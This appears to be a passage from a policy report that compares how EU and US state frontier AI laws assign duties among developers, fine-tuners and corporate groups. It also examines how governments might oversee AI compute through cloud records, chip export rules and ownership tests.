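A company that becomes a provider by modifying another company's model has duties on documentation, copyright and training data only for the modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model normally does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and manage the risks itself. The original provider keeps its duties for the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may have to comply.

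The states have no one-third rule. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and unrelated company B continues the training with another 4 × 10²⁵, the finished model's total training compute is 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the state threshold.

- **In the EU**, both companies are providers of models with presumed systemic risk. A is above 10²⁵, and B used 44% as much compute as A.
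- **In California and New York**, probably neither company is a frontier developer. Each definition asks how much computing the person itself has used or intends to use, and neither company reaches 10²⁶ alone.
- **In Illinois**, B may be a frontier developer. The law lacks the words about the person's own use, and the computing it counts includes the original training run.

If A and B planned this together, they could count as one developer in New York and Illinois, where the definition of a person includes a joint venture or a group "acting in concert". SB 53 has no such definition, and its affiliate rule adds up revenue but not compute. On a literal reading, a corporate group could divide a training run between two subsidiaries and keep each below the threshold, although a court might well decide that the parent had trained the model.

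### Four companies under the four laws

The next table assumes that the original models were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and that their developers operate in all four places.

| Case | EU | California and New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A division of a large group, such as Google DeepMind | The group company that puts the model on the market | The group company that trained the model, with the group's revenue added | Same |
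| An independent developer with large non-voting investors, such as Anthropic | The developer | The developer | Same |
| A small company whose staff and licence went to a larger one | The small company for models it still offers; the larger one for new models it releases | The small company for models it trained; the larger one once it begins training a frontier model | The larger company once it begins training; the small one's position is less clear |
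| A company that fine-tunes another's model | The original developer, and the fine-tuner if it uses more than a third of the original compute | The original developer, and the fine-tuner only if it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself | The original developer; the fine-tuner's position is less clear |

The Google company that trains a model may not be the one that sells it. California's law could then apply to the company that trains the model, and the EU's to the company that sells it. Under the state laws, the parent's revenue qualifies the developer as large, but the parent has no duties of its own unless it also trained the model.

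Amazon and Google don't take on duties for Claude just by owning Anthropic stock or selling Claude through their clouds. Under the EU guidelines, a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's site. In New York, companies that only use, license, host or build on others' models aren't frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amazon and Google can still have duties for models they train themselves.

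A company can still have duties under frontier AI laws after the people who trained its model leave in a licence-and-hire deal. California and New York cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so the company keeps its duties there. Illinois covers a person who "trains" one, which might not include a company that has stopped. The EU expects a provider to manage a model's systemic risks throughout the model's life, even if few of the people who understand it remain at the company.

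The payment can even increase the small company's duties. If the company has $20 million in ordinary sales and records a $650 million licence fee as revenue, its revenue for the year is $670 million, so it becomes a large frontier developer the following January, just after losing most of its researchers. Hiring those researchers does not by itself give the larger company duties under the state laws, though it probably has those duties already if it trains frontier models.

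A small fine-tuner usually has no duties as a developer in any of the four places. The main exception in the EU applies when the original developer clearly excludes its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product sold there. The guidelines then treat the second company as the provider, even if it did no training. The Commission wants someone to be responsible for every general-purpose model used in the EU.

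### Owners that a developer has to name

New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a statement giving their names, addresses and main owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone with an interest of at least 5%, including former owners from the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%.

Because of its stock market listing, Anthropic doesn't have to name Amazon or Google in its state filing, although each owns well over 5%. If OpenAI is still private when it files, it will have to name Microsoft. An analyst can find Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic's prospectus, but a reader who relied only on the state filings would wrongly conclude that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was the only large cross-holding.

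Developers must renew the statement when ownership of a frontier model changes. A non-exclusive licence does not change ownership, so a licence-and-hire deal might not lead to a new filing until the next regular renewal, unless it changes other information in the statement. Regular renewals are due every two years in New York and every year in Illinois.

The Illinois General Assembly also requires the state to publish a list of developers that have filed. The list could become a useful check on a count of frontier developers, especially because each developer's statement must give every name it does business under. But the list will leave out developers with less than $500 million in revenue and those that don't operate in Illinois.

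### Legal entity, corporate group or training run

The state laws combine all three targets. The training run determines whether anyone has duties, a legal entity bears them, and its corporate group's revenue determines how extensive they are. EU law uses the training run and the legal entity but gives the group almost no role.

Placing duties on a legal entity makes clear who must file a report and whom the state can sue. But a group can put a model in a subsidiary with few assets while the group's directors make the important decisions elsewhere. Counting the group's revenue as the subsidiary's brings the subsidiary under the stricter rules, but doesn't make the parent responsible for following them.

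Targeting the **corporate group** would close that gap but lead to more disputes over control. It could also overstate a developer's resources. An investment fund might control both a small lab and a hotel chain with $600 million in sales, without letting the lab use the hotels' money. Under the state laws, the lab would still count as large if it trained a frontier model.

The **training run** has the advantage that a developer can estimate its compute before it starts. The Commission chose compute partly because companies can check it easily. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that a Commission spokesperson called the test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. The Commission concedes in its guidelines that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Outsiders also can't easily check compute, whereas they can read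 a listed company's revenue in its accounts.

The first two states to write these laws both changed their tests for which companies are covered before settling on $500 million in revenue. California's bill originally set the threshold at $100 million. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the increase among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. The legislature said it aimed to follow the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it.

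New York's law originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended law uses revenue instead, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes as a narrower test. A start-up that raises $2 billion, spends half of it on training and sells nothing would have been a large developer under the old test but isn't under the new one.

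The original New York law also covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, as Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* explains. The amended text omits these models. A company that copies much of a frontier model's ability with less than 10²⁶ operations therefore has no duties under the amended law.

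Critics have objected to compute thresholds and other model-based rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that laws should target companies by features such as their total spending on AI research and development. Such laws would cover a company's internal practices as well as its individual models, and would not depend on the compute used in one training run.

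Spending is a better test than revenue for finding well-funded developers with little to sell. The state laws are most likely to place these companies in the lighter category. But spending is harder to check from outside, and companies could disagree about what counts as AI research. A law could use both figures, treating a frontier developer as large if its group exceeds either a revenue or a spending threshold. This test would still miss a dangerous model from a company that is small by both measures. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that such models may require further legislation.

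California may soon revise its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* consultation, which closed on 1 June 2026, asked for views on how to define "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". By law, the department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or releasing a model, and that outsiders can verify. These goals conflict because compute, which is known early, is hard to verify, and revenue, which is easier to verify, is known only after the year ends.

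The California Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them, because the final version of SB 53 dropped the power that earlier drafts gave the state's Attorney General to change the definitions directly, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. California will therefore be slower than the EU to correct a poor threshold, since the European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

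## Overseeing compute when its owner and user differ

Laws that base duties on the amount of compute used in training rely on developers to report it honestly. Most of the leading independent developers train on rented chips, so their suppliers have records that could confirm the reports. Those records show how many chips a customer had, but usually not what the customer did with them.

### Why governments look at chips

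*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main argument for overseeing AI through its hardware and credits Tim Hwang with an early version in 2018. People can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models, which makes them hard to track. Chips are physical objects, and the paper identifies four properties that make them easier to oversee.

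| Property | The argument in 2024 | Evidence since |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | Large-scale training takes thousands of chips and a lot of power | Epoch AI has estimated the large owners' fleets from public information, but its range for chips smuggled to China is very wide |
| Quantifiable | Companies can easily measure, report and verify compute | Outsiders find it much harder, as Epoch's wide interval for Google DeepMind shows |
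| Excludable | A supplier can keep a physical chip from a buyer | Customers have rented chips that they could not import |
| Few suppliers | A handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production | Still true; Akimitsu's HHI is 10,000 for leading-edge lithography and 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory |

Renting has weakened the original argument the most, because when a government blocks a shipment of chips, the buyer may still be able to rent the same kind of chips in another country.

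Any one government also has less power over concentrated supply than the scores would lead you to expect. Akimitsu points out that the most concentrated steps are under foreign or state control, where US antitrust law can't reach them. That leaves the US with export controls and industrial policy.

Sastry and colleagues discuss twelve possible mechanisms, from estimating developers' abilities with public data to disabling chips remotely, but disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. They also accept that compute is an incomplete guide to danger, partly because better algorithms and chips make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability.

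### What each company can see

A rule could place duties on any of five companies between the chip factory and the finished model.

| Target | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller | The number and type of chips, and the first buyer | The final user |
| Data-centre owner | The chips on the site, the power they draw, and the tenant | The tenant's own customers |
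| Cloud company | The customer's account, the chips rented and the hours | The purpose of the work, and chips the customer rents elsewhere |
| Renting developer | The model, the training run and all of its suppliers | Compute that resellers use to run its models |
| Ultimate parent | The group's subsidiaries, budgets and large contracts | Technical details that the lab keeps to itself |

Chip sellers may not know who ends up using their chips because, according to Epoch AI, their immediate customers can be companies that assemble servers and resell them. Even a developer may not know about all the compute running its models, since OpenAI has no operational control over the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's cloud customers.

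A cloud company's billing records can set an upper limit on the size of a training run:

training operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds rented

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100s for 30 days. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision often used for training, so together they can perform at most about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate. At 40% of it, a run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold in the US state laws. The developer might also have used the chips that month to answer customers' questions instead of training a model. The cloud company can therefore rule out a run above the maximum, but only the developer can say whether there was a training run and how large it was.

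### Combining owners' and users' records

Rules on the largest owners would cover most of the world's AI chips, since five companies owned 71% of them at the end of 2025. But these companies might report only that Anthropic had rented a certain number of chips, without identifying a model.

Rules on developers would identify the model, but they would have covered less of the world's compute, because the five leading US developers probably used under half of it. That share may grow quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the total triples. They would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five.

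A regulator that wanted to check a developer's report would have to add up records from all of its suppliers. The sum is easy to get wrong when one cloud company rents from another, as Microsoft does. In this invented example, a developer uses 120,000 chips:

| Reporting company | Customer it names | Chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud A | The developer | 60,000 |
| Cloud A | Cloud C | 20,000 |
| Cloud B | The developer | 40,000 |
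| Cloud C | The developer | 20,000 |

Cloud A's records alone would show half of the developer's compute. Adding all four lines gives 140,000, but this counts 20,000 chips twice, because Cloud C rents them from Cloud A and both companies report them. Adding only the lines that name the developer gives the correct total.

That requires every supplier to use the same identifier for the developer, or the regulator will have trouble matching records, as analysts do with company names. Each record also needs a date. Otherwise, a developer that moved 40,000 chips' worth of work from one cloud to another in June could appear to have used both sets of chips at once.

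### The US reporting proposals of 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, proposed two sets of reporting requirements in 2024. The first, proposed in January, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

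In September, BIS proposed collecting regular reports from US developers planning training runs above 10²⁶ operations and from companies with very large computing clusters. With both, a regulator could have compared the compute user's account with the owner's.

BIS had finalised neither proposal by January 2025. That month, President Trump revoked the executive order that was the basis for both the September 2024 proposal and the training reports in the January 2024 proposal. The January proposal's customer-identification rules also rested on a 2021 order, so they lost less of their legal basis. An analyst shouldn't assume that US cloud companies file either kind of report today. The state laws described earlier require some information from developers, but they don't require matching reports from cloud companies.

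### Chip rules that follow the ultimate parent

US chip controls long treated renting chips differently from buying them. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore need a licence to import a chip but not to rent the same chip in a third country.

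BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that exception. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

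The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS calculates this measure by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or about 0.3% of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. The rule counts data centres that share work across a network as one.

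A second part of the rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent are exempt from this part if the supplier files certain reports. The cases below show how the two parts combine.

| Data centre | Customer | Does the new rule require a licence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | An American developer | No, if the supplier files the reports |
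| US-owned, in Malaysia | A developer with a Chinese parent, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer's parent |
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | A Malaysian developer | Yes, because of the location |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | A Chinese group's Singaporean subsidiary, above the threshold | Yes, because of the customer's parent |
| Norwegian-owned, in Norway | A Chinese online shop's recommendation system | No, because the rule exempts these systems |

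The chip supplier or the data centre must get any licence required, but whether they need one can depend on who owns their customer. Judging the owner by its headquarters instead of its place of registration can change the result. For example, Alibaba's listed parent is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in China.

The rule also requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership by people in the restricted countries. This search is wider than the licence test needs. For example, it should flag a developer with a Singaporean parent and a large Chinese minority investor, but the investor's stake wouldn't by itself bring the developer under the parent test.

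The licence requirement can also apply after the chips arrive, if a data centre starts serving a restricted customer above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

This is closer to the customer checks in the 2024 proposal than anything the US had before, but its purpose is different. The test concerns the customer's parent company, so a data centre can comply without learning which model the customer is training.

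### The suspended 50% rule

BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. The law firm Fenwick explains that restrictions on a listed company historically did not apply to companies it owned. A listed company's subsidiary could therefore buy chips that its parent couldn't, unless another rule prevented it.

The Affiliates Rule closed that gap on 30 September 2025. It extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties owned at least half, individually or together (Thompson Hine, 2025). BIS modelled it on a rule the US Treasury uses for sanctions.

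Six weeks later BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade deal with China. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, warned that it would return automatically in November 2026 unless BIS acted. BIS has since extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026).

China also extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 US organisations by two months, citing the latest trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The two extensions suggest that the Affiliates Rule's future depends at least as much on trade negotiations as on how well it traces ownership.

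In early December 2026, then, the test based on a customer's ultimate parent is in force for chips, while the 50% test is not.

### Adding up ownership through two tiers

The law firm Lowenstein explains that the 50% rule applies to a company if listed parties, or unlisted companies that are themselves under the restrictions, own at least half of it. Thomson Reuters calls this a "cascade effect" because the restrictions pass down the chain of ownership.

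Suppose L and M are on the Entity List. L owns 50% of a holding company, H, which owns 35% of D, a company that runs data centres. M owns 15% of D directly. D's founder owns the other 50%, in shares with ten votes each.

1. L owns half of H, so the restrictions extend to H.
2. H's whole 35% stake in D now counts, even though L owns only half of H.
3. Adding M's 15% brings the total to 50%, so the restrictions extend to D.
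4. They also extend to any company in which D owns at least half.

Multiplying the stakes along the chain gives a very different number. L's economic interest in D is half of 35%, or 17.5%, and M's is 15%, so the two listed companies together have a claim on 32.5% of D. A control test gives a third result, that neither L nor M controls D, because the founder casts 500 of every 550 votes, or 91%.

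The table shows what happens if L's stake in H falls by one percentage point. It follows the Treasury's method, which counts an indirect stake only if listed parties own at least half of each company it runs through.

| L's position in H | Share of D that counts | Companies the 50% rule reaches | Economic interest of L and M in D | Companies L controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, no special board rights | 50% | H and D | 32.5% | Neither |
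| 49%, no special board rights | 15% | Neither | 32.15% | Neither |
| 49%, appoints most of the board | 15% | Neither | 32.15% | H |

The one-point change hardly affects anyone's economic interest, but it takes both companies outside the rule. In the last row, the rule does not cover H even though L runs it. The rule also would not cover a company that a listed party controlled entirely by contract, like the licensed companies in Alibaba's group.

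A supplier can apply the 50% rule with just a list of shareholders. A control test requires charters and contracts, which a foreign customer may not want to share. For screening thousands of customers, the 50% rule is probably the better first step, followed by a closer look at companies just under 50%.

Adding owners' stakes together would be a poor way to group frontier developers. Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation together held about 53% of OpenAI after its reorganisation, but they are not a single parent. Adding their stakes would make sense only if a rule treated both as members of the same restricted class.

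### Bills on remote access

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would go further than the November rule, which applies to shipments of chips and later changes in their use. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for foreign users' remote access itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

The House passed H.R. 2683 in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby, and the bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. It was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. Senators from both parties had introduced their own version in December 2025.

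The Cloud Security Act, a milder bill that two House members announced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). That might remove a legal worry for companies that already want to report, but it wouldn't produce complete records.

Other chip bills may pass as part of the annual defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that the Senate's version was set to include three, including the Chip Security Act. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, report that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will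 lapse.

### Privacy and cost

Identifying a customer reveals less than inspecting its work, but both can expose sensitive information. A list of who rents large clusters could show competitors or foreign spies which developer is preparing a new model. Inspecting the work could expose trade secrets, or personal data if the customer is a hospital.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing from oversight and developing ways to monitor workloads without revealing their contents. Such monitoring still needed research when they wrote. A simpler safeguard is to divide the reporting. Cloud companies could report customers and chip-hours, developers could report models and training runs, and only the regulator would see both. A cloud company such as Google would also not have to examine the work of Anthropic, a competitor.

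BIS estimates that an export licence application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, but tracing a customer's owners through several countries can take far longer. The cost of compliance falls more heavily on small cloud companies. A $1 million compliance team would take up 2% of revenue at a company that earns $50 million and 0.001% at one that earns $100 billion. A high threshold exempts companies whose customers all rent small amounts of compute, but it doesn't help a small cloud company with one large customer, which is the kind of business that might otherwise compete with the biggest clouds.

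### Easier oversight and more powerful companies

If a few companies own most of the chips, a regulator has fewer reports to check and fewer companies to call in an emergency. But an oversight scheme that relies on those companies may strengthen them. They would learn more about the developers that rent from them, and a government that depended on their help might hesitate to challenge them over prices or mergers.

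The government would gain power too. If officials could cut off a developer by instructing three or four suppliers, they might use that power in disputes unrelated to safety. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of overseeing compute. They recommend using controls only where the risk justifies acting in advance, reviewing them regularly and giving procedural protection to those affected.

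Whether this trade-off is unavoidable depends on where regulators start counting chips. Very few factories make leading-edge chips. With a register that started at the chipmakers, regulators could trace those chips to a hundred cloud companies, as long as each company reported its resales and large customers. Processing a hundred reports instead of five would be little extra work for a government. Oversight is therefore a weak reason to tolerate a concentrated cloud market, although a regulator that needed to stop a training run within hours would find it easier to deal with five companies than a hundred.

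When different companies own and use compute, a regulator can check one company's records against the other's. This separation may not last. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. SpaceX already owns most of the chips its lab uses. When a developer supplies its own compute, a regulator has to check the developer's reports against chip sellers' deliveries, the data centres' power use or a site inspection.
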